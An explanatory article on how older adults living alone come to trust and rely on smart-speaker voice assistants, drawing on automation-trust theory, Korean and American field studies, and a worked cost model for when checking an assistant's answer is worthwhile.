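# Trust, reliance and over-reliance on voice assistants among older adults living alone

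## Voice assistants in the homes of older people who live alone

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud. Most people use one on a smart speaker (a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection), a smart display (a smart speaker with a screen) or a phone. Familiar examples are Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. In South Korea, where local governments have put speakers in the homes of many older people living alone, a common one is SK Telecom's NUGU.

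Voice assistants can appeal to older people who live alone because they don't require typing, reading small print or walking across the room to a light switch. But if a reminder never sounds or an answer is wrong, no one else is at home to notice.

### What happens to a spoken request

A woman who wants her speaker to remind her to take a tablet at eight first says the wake word, the name or phrase that activates the device. Until she does, a small program on the speaker's own chip compares the sound in the room with the pattern of the wake word and ignores whatever does not match, which uses only electricity. Amazon's newest Echo Dot speaker has a chip that also filters out background noise, which should help in a room where the television is always on (Amazon, 2026).

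After a match, the speaker on most systems sends the words that follow over the home's Wi-Fi to the company's servers, where speech recognition turns the sound into text. Software then interprets the text, working out that this is a request for a reminder, what it is for and when it is due. "Eight" could mean morning or evening. The system then stores the reminder in her account. For a lamp it would send a switching command, and for a question it would look up or compose an answer. Speech synthesis turns the reply into audio, and the speaker plays it. If the reply confirms the wrong hour, hearing it properly is her one easy chance to catch the mistake.

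Yun, Yoon and colleagues built a care app for older Koreans that follows much the same sequence of steps. Speech-to-text software transcribes the person's words, a system of large language models identifies the person's intention and composes a reply, and a NUGU speaker controls devices in the home.

Every step needs power, and most smart speakers have no battery. Recognition, interpretation and most answers also need a working internet connection and working servers. A speaker with power but no internet may still light up at its wake word but do almost nothing useful. A phone can fall back on its battery and a mobile network. Processing is moving a little towards the device, and Apple (2026) runs its new Siri AI partly on the device and partly on its servers. Even so, an older person with an ordinary speaker should assume that the assistant will not work if the router fails.

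### Command-based and LLM-based assistants

Assistants now differ most in how they interpret speech. A command-based assistant matches what the user says to a fixed set of requests and keeps little of the conversation. According to Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free*, users of the old Alexa had to know its keywords or key phrases. When a user words a request wrongly, the assistant usually apologizes or responds with something irrelevant, so the failure is annoying but at least obvious.

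An LLM-based assistant generates its replies with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more. The user can phrase a request in almost any words, change her mind halfway and ask a follow-up. But the model can also produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A Consumer Reports reviewer who lived with the LLM-based Alexa+ found it much better than the old assistant, especially for controlling the home, but occasionally ran into the odd glitches familiar from AI chatbots.

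In late 2026 both kinds are in use, sometimes under nearly the same name and on the same model of speaker. Amazon opened Alexa+ to all its US customers in February. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription scheme, get it at no extra charge, and everyone else pays $19.99 a month (Amazon, 2026). A free version is available in the app and on the web but not on Echo speakers, according to Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+*, so an older person who has an Echo but no Prime membership is left with the old Alexa unless they take on another monthly bill. Other countries are further behind. Japan got Alexa+ only on October 29, as early access, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

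Google began replacing Assistant on its speakers with the LLM-based Gemini for Home in autumn 2025. Owners can still choose between the two, but *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google will retire Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists 20 countries with early access, which do not include South Korea. Owners who switch to Gemini switch every compatible device in the home and cannot go back. Google suggests that owners who are unsure which assistant they have look up the name of its voice in the app, since Assistant voices are named after colours, such as Red, and Gemini voices after plants, such as Pothos.

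Apple is the latest of the three to bring an LLM-based assistant to a speaker. It announced Siri AI in June for recent phones, tablets, computers and watches. Its new speaker, the HomePod mini 2, went on sale on October 30 without Siri AI, as Apple had said it would (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won’t have Siri AI at launch*). A test version reached that speaker around December 1, with general release due the same month (Pandey, 2026, *HomePod mini 2’s biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*). The original HomePod mini will not get Siri AI (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini*), so its owners keep the command-based Siri.

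Any home study from before 2025 that used an ordinary Echo or Google speaker tested a command-based assistant. Its findings on reminders may apply reasonably well to newer assistants, but its findings on wrong answers or companionship may not.

### What the assistant does in the home

The simplest uses are reminders, alarms and timers, which Google includes in its free tier along with calendars and lists. Voice assistants also answer questions aloud, such as what the weather is or why the dishwasher will not drain. Controlling lights, locks and thermostats by voice can matter more to someone with bad knees or poor sight than to younger buyers, but it requires compatible equipment and somebody to set it up.

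Residents can use a voice assistant to call for help through an ordinary hands-free phone call or a staffed service. In Seodaemun, a district of Seoul, a resident shouts a set phrase to the NUGU speaker, which alerts a care centre, a care manager and a night-time security firm. Staff at the centre check what has happened and, if the case is urgent, connect the person to 119, the Korean emergency number, according to Asia Economy's *Seodaemun-gu AI Caregiver Project Plays a Vital Role in Supporting Vulnerable Groups*.

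Relatives and care services can also use voice assistants to check on an older person from outside the home. Age in Place Tech's *Voice and AI*, a 2022 post by an American industry analyst, lists hands-free video calls that let a relative "drop in" among the uses for older customers. One of Amazon's new speakers has a camera that lets the owner see the room from the Alexa app, and a son or daughter with access to the account could presumably do the same. A care service can automate the check-ins. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* describes a Korean public health programme in which, for six months, a NUGU speaker asked each participant simple wellness questions at a time the participant had chosen. The system logged whether the person responded and, by default, flagged the case for review after three days without a response.

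Extended conversation is the newest of these uses. Command-based assistants offer jokes and stock replies, but Amazon reports that customers hold conversations with Alexa+ that sometimes span days, because it keeps the context. Reminders are free on Google's speakers, but the open-ended conversation mode, Gemini Live, requires a subscription that a lonely person on a small pension would have to pay for.

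### Telephone check-ins and companion robots

Programmes that use smart speakers often include two related technologies as well, and it is easy to credit the speaker with results that came from one of the other two.

A telephone check-in service calls the person at intervals to ask how they are. The call may come from a volunteer, a recorded menu or, more recently, a conversational AI system. The person only has to answer the phone, and needs no new equipment or wake word. The service is available only during the call, so someone who falls at another time cannot call out to it for help. It also cannot switch on a lamp. The rural Korean programme used automated well-being calls alongside its speakers, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

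A companion robot has a body, often a soft one. Hyodol, a Korean talking doll in the shape of a child, starts conversations itself and had about 7,000 dialogue scenarios in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. It also sends daily information about its owner to the owner's children and social workers. By 2021 its maker had supplied about 3,000 of the dolls to 50 local governments. Another Korean robot, Dasom, has a screen and plays videos. An ordinary smart speaker mostly waits for its wake word, although the NUGU speakers in the rural programme also spoke first, on a schedule. Findings about the moods of robot owners are weak evidence about speakers, because living with a doll that a person can hold and pat is a different experience.

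### How many people live alone, and how many use one

In South Korea, 22.1 percent of older people lived alone in 2024, up from 16 percent in 2000, according to The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026). They numbered about 1.6 million, according to 2021 government data reported by Aju Daily. In the United States, one-third of people aged 65 and over and 58 percent of those aged 80 and over lived alone, according to a 2022 Age in Place Tech post. The post gives no source for either figure, and both look high. The figure for those aged 80 and over may be a share of households rather than of people, which would make living alone look more common than it is.

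Figures on use are even less precise. The same post reported that 95 million American adults had smart speakers. South Korea had about four million smart speakers in 2019. Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home* cites a 2026 finding by AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, that half of adults aged 50 and over use at least one type of smart-home technology. That category includes security systems, lighting and cleaning devices. None of these figures is specific to older people who live alone and talk to a speaker.

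The nearest figure to such a count comes from SK Telecom. In 2020, a year after the company began giving free speakers to older people living alone, seven in ten of them used the device daily, according to Jo, in *AI Speaker Calls 119 After Hearing "Aria! Help Me"*. The company released this figure for the anniversary, and it covers only people who received the speaker as part of a care service. People who are given a speaker as a present and get no further help may well use it less.

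### How the device gets there

Some older people buy a speaker themselves, and others get one from a son or daughter, who often sets it up and may keep control of the account. Landlords also provide them. *Like another human being in the room* (Astell and Clayton, 2024) describes a scheme in which a supported housing provider worked with a technology company to try out speakers among its oldest residents.

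In South Korea, older people often get voice assistants through public programmes. *Silver Friend* (Kim, 2019) describes an early programme of the same name, run by public bodies and the SK group as a corporate social responsibility project. It began with 90 older people on low incomes who lived alone in rental housing that the government had bought. The project aimed to reduce loneliness, and to improve the response to emergencies through the NUGU speaker's voice recognition and a system that monitored its data. A speaker can reduce loneliness but work poorly in emergencies, or the reverse, so success at one aim is weak evidence of success at the other.

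Later schemes have followed the same pattern. Asia Economy's *Ulju-gun Prevents Solitary Deaths of Elderly Living Alone Using AI Speakers* reported that Ulju County, in the south-east, had signed an agreement to put speakers into 100 homes of people aged 60 or over living alone, with the stated aim of preventing solitary deaths. The national health ministry is preparing a wider "smart home for seniors" project that would include companion robots. Officials say the reason is a shortage of carers, which a presidential committee expects to reach 990,000 by 2043.

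How people get a speaker affects the help they have when it stops working. Participants in a staffed programme can ring someone, whereas people who bought the speaker in a shop have a help page.

### What living alone changes

In a shared home, other people correct much of what a voice assistant gets wrong. A husband may hear a reminder that his wife slept through, a daughter may correct the assistant when it says the pharmacy opens on Sundays, or someone may notice that the device is unplugged. A person living alone has nobody at home to do this, and some have very little contact with other people. Ahn So-hyun, a 72-year-old in Seoul who is nearly blind, told The Korea Herald that she spends most days without speaking to anyone.

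Living alone also makes the device harder to set up and repair. Green (2026) reports in *How useful is AI for older adults?* that AARP found home technology for older people can fall short because of complicated setup, unclear instructions and homes that do not suit it. These obstacles are small in a household with one confident user, but they can lead someone who lives alone to stop using the speaker. Software changes add to the difficulty. If a relative accepts Google's upgrade in the app, the older person's assistant changes permanently, and the person may first learn of it when the speaker answers in an unfamiliar voice.

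The hardest case is when a speaker records no activity. Under the rural programme's three-day rule, a speaker that came unplugged on Monday might go unnoticed until Thursday. The log would probably look the same if the owner had gone to stay with a sister or had fallen in the hall.

Trust is the attitude that the assistant will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the assistant says or leaving a task to it. A person with nobody else to ask may rely on the assistant without trusting it much.

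## How trust in a voice assistant forms

Researchers studied trust in machines long before smart speakers existed, mostly in cockpits, factories and ships. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) brought that research together. It defines trust as an attitude that applies when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to harm.

Trust matters when a person cannot be sure that a voice assistant will do what she asks and has something to lose if it doesn't. Someone who asks a speaker for a song loses nothing if it plays the wrong one, so the request involves little trust. Asking it to wake her for a hospital appointment requires more trust, because she cannot be sure that it will and will miss the appointment if it doesn't.

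In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape how much a person trusts it, and trust shapes what the person intends to do. The intention leads to behaviour unless something interferes, such as lack of time, the effort of using the machine, workload or the person's confidence in doing the job themselves. A woman who trusts her speaker's reminders may stop setting them because each one takes four attempts. Her neighbour may trust the reminders less but set them daily because he can no longer read his own handwriting. How often people use a speaker is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

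### What the assistant does, how it works and what it is for

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done. If a woman's reminder to take her eight o'clock tablet has sounded on each of the past 30 mornings, that record is a ground for trusting it. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the job. If she knows that the speaker depends on her router, she will not count on it during a power cut. Purpose is why its makers built it and whether she is using it for that. An ordinary smart speaker is a consumer product for music, questions and household control. Someone who knows this has a reason not to treat it as a fall alarm, even if it has always worked for everyday tasks.

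People also infer from an assistant's success at one task that it will succeed at others, which can lead them to trust it without good reason. After a month of punctual reminders, a man may conclude that the speaker is dependable in general, and then that it would pick up his voice if he called from the bathroom floor. The reminders aren't evidence that it would, because that depends on the microphone, whether the door is closed and how loudly he can call after a fall.

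Drawing on research on trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust tends to be volatile when it has only one basis. Most new owners of a speaker can judge it only by its performance, so if it fails to respond one morning, they can lose the trust they built over a month of reliable use. An owner who also understands that the speaker failed because the router was off can blame the router and keep using the speaker.

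Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add that it should be specific, meaning that people judge each function separately instead of trusting "Alexa" equally for every task. A user with specific trust might rely on the kitchen timer almost completely, on the weather forecast to a fair extent and on an answer about drug doses hardly at all. Trust can also be specific to a particular time, as when someone stops relying on the speaker during a storm that may cut the internet. Whether relying on the assistant for a given task is a mistake also depends on how serious an error would be and how easily the person could check for one.

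People who are inclined to trust automation may be better at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, against 18.7 percent for the others. The experiment used laboratory automation, so it is weak evidence about an 80-year-old with a voice assistant, but it is a reason not to mistake a trusting temperament for gullibility.

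### Trust in the device and trust in the company

An older person can trust a smart speaker's competence without trusting the company that makes it. Lee and See describe a similar distinction in workplaces, where employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and goodwill, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether it supports them and treats them fairly. A woman may be sure her timer will ring but distrust what Amazon does with recordings from her kitchen. Another may assume that Amazon's speaker will be just as reliable at summoning help because she has shopped with the company for 20 years without trouble.

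*Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies in which older people talked about trusting or distrusting technology. Good experiences mostly built trust slowly and within a familiar brand. For example, people who had used Microsoft products at work were open to other products from the same company. Bad experiences affected trust more widely. After someone hacked her Facebook account, one woman would no longer say a password aloud because she believed that smartphones could listen in. If voice assistants follow the same pattern, a company's good reputation may persuade someone to try a speaker, but an account hacked years earlier may put them off one that works well.

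Much of the distrust in these studies was about where personal information goes, more than about how well the technology works. It did not always stop people from using the technology. One participant used a password manager but also kept a copy of the passwords, explaining that "the fact that I have a back-up says I don't trust it". This arrangement is sensible for someone who lives alone because it gives them a fallback.

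Trust can also recover after a failure, though it may take another person's help. One man with cognitive impairment stopped using mobile phones for a while after one with GPS failed him on a walk. He began to trust them again only after his partner introduced a new phone that proved reliable. Someone living alone might never have tried the new phone. Risvy and colleagues cover many technologies and older people in general, so the patterns they describe can only indicate what may happen with smart speakers.

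The company can also change the software that an older person trusts. When an owner switches a Google speaker from Assistant to Gemini, the device looks the same, and the trust built up with the old software carries over to the new. But years of correctly set timers are not evidence of how rarely a language model invents an answer.

### Eight weeks with an Echo Dot

*I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone* (Tang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) studied how trust formed among 13 people living alone in the American Midwest. Their average age was 76, and 12 of them were women. None had used a voice assistant before, all had Wi-Fi and a smartphone, and a screening test had found no significant cognitive impairment. Researchers visited each home, installed an Amazon Echo Dot and a smart light bulb, taught the participant basic commands, and left a list of examples and a troubleshooting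 sheet. They checked in every week for eight weeks, then returned to interview the participants, who kept the devices.

Most participants were hesitant at first. Six doubted that the speaker would be useful, and five doubted that they could work it. Wording was a persistent difficulty, and eight complained that they had to phrase their requests too precisely. The speaker also mistook "puree" for "parade". When one participant asked for a reminder of an appointment, the speaker reminded her without saying what the appointment was.

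Another woman learned that saying "cancel the alarm" instead of "turn off the alarm" deleted a recurring alarm, which she then had to set again. In Lee and See's terms, she learned something about process from a failure of performance. She also used an alarm for her medication. Tang and colleagues do not say whether that was the alarm she deleted, but it could easily have been.

After eight weeks, 11 of the 13 participants said they were totally comfortable with the speaker or had begun to rely on it in their daily routine. One said she was "not going to go without it". Tang and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of the 11 came to rely on it. They count comfort and reliance together at one point, say at another that comfort grew into reliance for all 11, and in their conclusion mention reliance only for "several participants". Participants mostly used the speaker for simple things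 like alarms, reminders, weather, music and grocery lists. One woman saw the voice-controlled light as a way to avoid hitting a chair in the dark and falling.

All 13 participants described the speaker mainly as a useful tool, and 12 reported no change in their sense of social connection. One did not see how "that gadget helps anything with loneliness". Twelve still appreciated its presence, including the morning greetings and jokes, and one participant called such exchanges "signs of life". But the assistant could not keep a conversation going. The paper's title comes from a participant who received a personal greeting, wanted to reply and found that the assistant had stopped listening.

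The questionnaire scores look more encouraging than the interviews. Participants' average score on three questions about loneliness rose from 6.62 before using the speaker to 7.92 afterward, on a scale from 3 to 9 where higher scores meant less loneliness. Tang and colleagues rightly do not attribute this rise to the speaker. They had no comparison group, and weekly contact with researchers could account for some of it.

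The sample was also narrow. All 13 participants were white, and recruiting at senior centres would have missed people who rarely leave home. The speaker was a command-based Echo Dot, so people might judge a conversational assistant differently.

The researchers' support matters even more. Nobody in the study had to set up the speaker alone, which one participant said would probably have been very frustrating. The study is good evidence that people living alone can come to rely on a speaker when someone supports them, but weak evidence about what happens without support. It also cannot show whether participants' trust was well calibrated, because the researchers did not count how often the alarms and reminders failed.

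### Help from family and from training

Relatives also provided support. Five of Tang and colleagues' participants said that children or grandchildren had introduced them to the technology, and six learned new uses by watching relatives. One woman's daughter encouraged her to ask for music, and they played "The Wheels on the Bus" and the hokey pokey. According to Lee and See, people's trust often starts with reputation and gossip, before they have any experience of their own, so a daughter who uses a speaker every day can persuade a parent to trust one.

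This kind of help can leave gaps in the user's understanding. Another participant discovered that calls to a daughter, which had worked without problems, had been going through Alexa because the family had set it up that way. A person who does not know that calls depend on the speaker cannot guess why they might stop working.

Organised training can also help. Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, interviewed ten residents of an assisted living community in a large American city, aged 70 to 86, who had used Alexa for at least a year. A start-up, Soundmind, had installed the speakers and demonstrated them in person. Staff gave out a weekly one-page flyer of things to try, such as asking how many days remained until Thanksgiving. Six of the ten said they had learned from the flyers, and six mentioned the demonstrations.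 Residents also learned by trial and error.

All ten participants used Alexa at least twice a day, according to the University of Michigan's *‘Alexa, set the alarm for me to take my medication’* (2023). Robin Brewer, one of the researchers, concluded that "we have been using the wrong approach to introduce these technologies".

These interviews cannot establish whether Brewer is right, because a staff member helped to find residents who had already used Alexa for a year, so anyone who had the same training and gave up was not in the sample. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an earlier study by Trajkova and colleagues, in which residents of a care community used their speakers less or abandoned them, and preferred phones and laptops for music, weather and searches. Upadhyay and colleagues think their findings could apply to people in ordinary homes, but someone would have to keep sending those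 people the flyers.

Learning also takes longer than many studies last. One of Tang and colleagues' participants said she had only really got into using the speaker in the last few weeks. For *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater put Echo Dots in the homes of seven older people for three weeks. According to Upadhyay and colleagues' summary, participants valued the speaker for finding information but used it less over time for music, timers and reminders, and had trouble remembering the commands. A trial that short may end after the novelty has worn off but before people have become good at using the device.

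### Phantom friend or box with information

Trust also depends on what people take the assistant to be, including whether they personify it, meaning they treat or describe it as a person. In *“Phantom Friend” or “Just a Box with Information”*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) asked how older people categorise the assistant in a smart speaker, and whether they think of it as just another object, like a toaster. The same participant could treat the assistant as company at one moment and as a source of information at another.

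A woman who sees a voice assistant as a box with information expects correct answers and working commands. She can judge it on its performance, and she will probably use something else if it keeps failing. A woman who sees it as a friend may expect it to remember what she said yesterday, notice that she sounds unwell and perhaps do something about it. She is trusting its goodwill, which belongs to what Lee and See call purpose. But an ordinary speaker waits for its wake word, so it will not check on her if she has not spoken to it by noon, as a friend who usually heard from her in the morning might.

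Seeing a voice assistant as a friend can also lead to disappointment. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study had hoped for "more of a person feeling" and found the speaker less attractive than she had expected, though she did not dislike it.

The words people use for a voice assistant are a poor guide to whether they see it as a person or a tool, and an older person who thanks Alexa may just be polite. Niharika Mathur, who has interviewed older users about their assistants, told Georgia Tech that they usually call Alexa "she" and humanise such systems much more than young people do. But Tang and colleagues' participants also said "she" and "her" while describing the speaker as a tool.

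### The same facts in a different tone

Designers can encourage people to see an assistant as a friend by making it sound warm. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested how tone affects trust. They recruited 140 older Americans, aged 66 on average, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants watched illustrated storyboards with sound about Arthur, an older man who lives alone, and Robin, a fictional LLM-based assistant. In each storyboard, Robin gave Arthur a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why.

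Robin had four personalities: agreeable, disagreeable, outgoing and reserved. Each participant heard only one, with 35 people in each group. Robin's explanations cited either Arthur's past conversations with it or current conditions in the home, such as sensor readings. Half of the situations were routine, such as meals and errands, and half were emergencies, such as fire hazards. Everyone saw 16 storyboards, covering both sources and both kinds of situation, and gave ratings after every four. GPT-5 wrote the explanations from instructions for each personality, and one synthetic voice read them all in a neutral tone.

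One reminder was about taking out the rubbish. In the version that cited past conversations, both the agreeable and the disagreeable Robin said that Arthur preferred to do this on Thursday mornings after breakfast, and that it was Thursday morning. The agreeable Robin added that it thought a reminder now "might be helpful", while the disagreeable Robin told him to "take it out now".

People who heard the agreeable Robin rated it higher than people who heard the disagreeable one on six of the seven measures, including trust (r = 0.33) and reliance (r = 0.31). Here r is the rank-biserial correlation, which is based on pairing every person in one group with every person in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the person who heard the agreeable Robin gave the higher rating, minus the share in which the other person did. An r of 0 means that neither group tended to give higher ratings,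 while an r of 0.33 means that the person who heard the agreeable Robin gave the higher trust rating in about two-thirds of pairs, with ties split evenly. The 95 percent confidence interval for trust ran from 0.07 to 0.57, so the real effect could be slight or quite large.

The exception was perceived intelligence, where the two groups hardly differed (r = 0.05). A pleasant manner seems to have made people trust Robin more without making it seem cleverer. But about half of the answers on intelligence were at the top of the scale, which could have hidden a small difference. Whether Robin was outgoing or reserved made no detectable difference overall.

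The source of the facts had a smaller effect. On a five-point scale, explanations that cited current conditions in the home scored 0.17 points higher for reliance and 0.10 points higher for trust than explanations that cited past conversations. Mathur and colleagues found no difference for routine reminders. The gain came from the emergencies, where reliance was 0.36 points higher and trust 0.25 points higher. This makes sense, since a sensor reading from the stove is better evidence of a fire hazard than something Arthur said last week.

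The effect of tone on trust is harder to justify. The agreeable and disagreeable Robins took the same actions and cited the same facts, so they were equally reliable. The two groups still gave different trust ratings, so at least one group's trust did not match what Robin could do.

Mathur and colleagues did not include a neutral Robin, so their experiment cannot show whether the agreeable wording raised trust or the disagreeable wording lowered it. Participants called the disagreeable Robin "rude", "condescending" and "snarky", which makes the second explanation quite plausible.

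An older person learns little about a voice assistant's reliability from its tone. Among people, a considerate tone often goes with goodwill, which is a fair reason for trust. But Robin's manners came from instructions to a language model, and a company can give those instructions as easily to an assistant that is often wrong as to one that is usually right. Whether a warm tone also makes people check an assistant's answers less is a separate question.

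Participants also rated storyboards rather than using the assistant at home. They said how far they would rely on Robin, but none had to leave the house or take a tablet on its advice. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and only the cartoon character in the storyboards was vulnerable. The session took about half an hour, whereas Tang and colleagues' participants formed their views over weeks of use, including many failures. Robin's sensors were always right, so nobody had to decide what to do after a false alarm.

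The participants also differed from many older people who live alone. They were fairly young, they took part in online studies, and 84 percent had more than a little experience with voice assistants. In a real home, a polite assistant might soon lose its advantage if it kept making mistakes, or its politeness might make people more willing to tolerate the mistakes.

An earlier experiment found similar effects when older people spoke to an assistant themselves. Zhong and Ma (2022), in *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, tested 106 people aged 61 to 84 in Panzhihua, China. Participants read out scripted questions about diet, exercise and colds to what they believed was a working assistant, while an experimenter played recorded answers through a speaker. About half heard plain answers, and the rest heard answers with small talk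 and encouragement. Every participant saw the assistant presented as two cartoon characters, the ordinary Xiao Li and the medically trained Doctor Li.

Trust in the assistant's ability averaged 4.20 with the chatty style and 3.83 with the plain one. Giving the assistant a doctor's title made a slightly larger difference. Doctor Li, a synthetic voice with a picture, averaged 4.25 and Xiao Li averaged 3.78, although both gave the same answers. One participant preferred Doctor Li because "she graduated from a medical university and has experience".

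Zhong and Ma's comparison of styles is less well controlled than the one with Robin, because some of the chatty answers contained slightly more information. Style seemed to matter most to people who never used digital devices, whose trust averaged 4.00 with chat and 3.25 without, but there were only 11 of them, and only three heard the chatty version. Living situation made no significant difference, but only 14 participants lived alone, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

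### What people living alone want explained

An explanation can give an older person a better basis than tone for deciding whether to trust an assistant. *Categorizing Sources of Information for Explanations in Conversational AI Systems* (Mathur, Mynatt and Zubatiy, 2024) argues that a home assistant could draw on many sources of information and offer several explanations for a single question. Niharika Mathur then led a study, published in 2026, of which explanations older people want. According to Georgia Tech, she interviewed 23 older adults who live alone and use assistants such as Alexa and Google Home.

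The study covered four kinds of explanation. An assistant could cite past conversations, conditions such as the indoor temperature, the person's activity around the home, or its own internal reasoning, expressed as a confidence percentage. The interviewees trusted the assistant more when it used any of the first three, and most disliked the percentages. Mathur said that when an assistant is 92 percent confident, older people want to know where the figure comes from. By contrast, she said, other research has found that younger people like such numbers and tend to rely on them too much.

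People who live alone have good reason to feel this way. If the speaker says the kitchen is cold, a woman can go and feel whether it is. If it says she asked for the reminder on Sunday, she may remember doing so. But she can't check a figure of 92 percent, and nobody else is at home to ask.

An accurate confidence percentage would tell an older user how far to trust the assistant, but designers may have to convey doubt in a form she can check. "The bedroom sensor has sent nothing since noon" would probably be more useful to her than a lower percentage.

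The interviewees also wanted the assistant to be direct and factual when their safety was at stake, and more conversational at other times. The storyboard experiment supports this only in part. Mathur and colleagues found no sign that the agreeable Robin's advantage was smaller in emergencies than in routine reminders, so people do not seem to want bluntness even in emergencies, though a polite alert can still be short. In emergencies, trust in the reserved Robin was about half a point higher when it cited sensor readings than when it cited past conversations, while trust in the outgoing Robin did not change detectably. Mathur and colleagues are cautious about this last result, which comes from a few combinations of personality and situation.

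The kind of explanation these interviewees preferred can also mislead. If a sensor is faulty, the assistant can give a wrong reason that sounds as concrete as a correct one, and in an emergency the person may have no time to check it.

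## When reliance becomes over-reliance

Over-reliance on a voice assistant means relying on it without a check or a fallback when the likelihood and consequences of an error justify having one. A check is anything that could show that the assistant is wrong, such as a hospital letter giving the appointment time. A fallback is another way to do the task, such as using an alarm clock.

Whether someone over-relies on a voice assistant depends on what would happen if it failed. It does not depend on how fond they are of the assistant, how often they speak to it or whether they could manage without it, although these are easy to confuse with over-reliance.

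A man who cannot manage without his glasses depends on them completely, but hardly anyone would say he over-relies on them, because he almost always notices when something is wrong with them and probably keeps an old pair. A woman who is nearly blind may depend just as much on her smart speaker for the time, the radio and the lights. She over-relies on it only if a failure could do her real harm and she could reasonably have arranged an alternative.

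A woman who asks for the weather ten times a day is a heavy user, but she is not over-reliant, because a wrong forecast only means she gets wet and she can check it by looking out of the window. It could become over-reliance if she used the forecast to decide whether the front steps were free of ice.

A man might barely use his speaker but have cancelled his pendant alarm because he assumes he could shout to the speaker if he fell. He has no other way to call for help. A record of his use would show only a song or two a month, yet he depends on the speaker at all hours in case of an emergency. This is serious over-reliance. If he could not afford a pendant, or no alarm service covered his village, he would be in the same danger, but the problem would be his lack of options more than his judgement.

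A person can trust an assistant highly without over-relying on it, because the assistant may deserve that trust. Trust and reliance also do not always change together. Pak et al. (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, found that person-like features in a decision aid changed trust mainly among younger adults, but changed how much both younger and older adults depended on the aid. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study of people taking over when automation fails, found that participants were more likely to deal with problems the automation had missed when they trusted it more than usual, 1.36 times more likely for each extra point of trust. Perhaps participants felt better about the automation when they were coping well. Whatever the reason, a trust questionnaire cannot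 replace observing what people do.

Automation researchers often use the terms misuse and disuse, which Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is rejecting or neglecting automation that would have helped. Researchers also use the term complacency, which Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, defines as monitoring and checking what the automation does too little.

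Disuse can start with a misunderstanding. In 2003 the American company Honeywell tested the Independent LifeStyle Assistant, a monitoring system for older people, in 11 homes. Ho, Kiff and colleagues, in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, report that one user complained that the system reminded her to take medication she had taken half an hour earlier. She had taken it one minute outside the period the system allowed around each dose. The system was working as designed, but to her it looked like a mistake, and such apparent errors led at least one user to distrust the system. If a user gives up reminders for that reason and then forgets her tablets, she is no safer than someone who trusts a reminder that has stopped working.

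### When a check is worth making

Suppose a speaker tells a woman that the hospital transport will come for her at two o'clock. A letter with the correct time is on the fridge. Whether she should get up and read it depends on four quantities:

- e, the chance that the speaker is wrong
- d, the chance that the check would reveal the error
- L, the loss if nobody notices the error
- c, the cost of checking, in the same units as L

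If she does not check, her expected loss is e × L. If she does, she pays c for certain, and she still suffers the loss when the speaker is wrong and the check fails to show it. Her expected loss is then c + e × (1 − d) × L. Checking is worthwhile when this second figure is the smaller one, which works out as

e × d × L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing the appointment would cause her 100 units of trouble (L), the letter would reveal an error nine times out of ten (d), and the walk to the fridge is half a unit of trouble. If the speaker gets such things wrong 5 percent of the time (e), looking at the letter spares her an average of e × d × L = 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 units. That is nine times the trouble of the walk, so she should look.

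But she doesn't know the error rate. If she believes it is 0.5 percent, her sum comes to 0.45, slightly less than the effort of getting up (c), and she stays in her chair. Her reasoning is sound, but the actual error rate is ten times what she believes. The break-even error rate is c divided by d × L, or about 0.56 percent, which is one wrong answer in 180. She can't easily learn from experience whether her speaker's error rate is above or below that. A speaker that is wrong 5 percent of the time has about a one-in-five chance of getting 30 answers in a row right, and she will discover some of its mistakes only if she checks.

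The other quantities matter as much as the error rate. This table changes them one or two at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | e | d | L | c | e × d × L | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can read the letter on the fridge | 5% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| The same, but with the error rate she believes in | 0.5% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| She cannot read the letter and must phone the hospital | 5% | 0.9 | 100 | 6 | 4.5 | No |
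| She asks the speaker again | 5% | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes, but it misses most errors |
| A neighbour will knock if she isn't outside in time | 5% | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |

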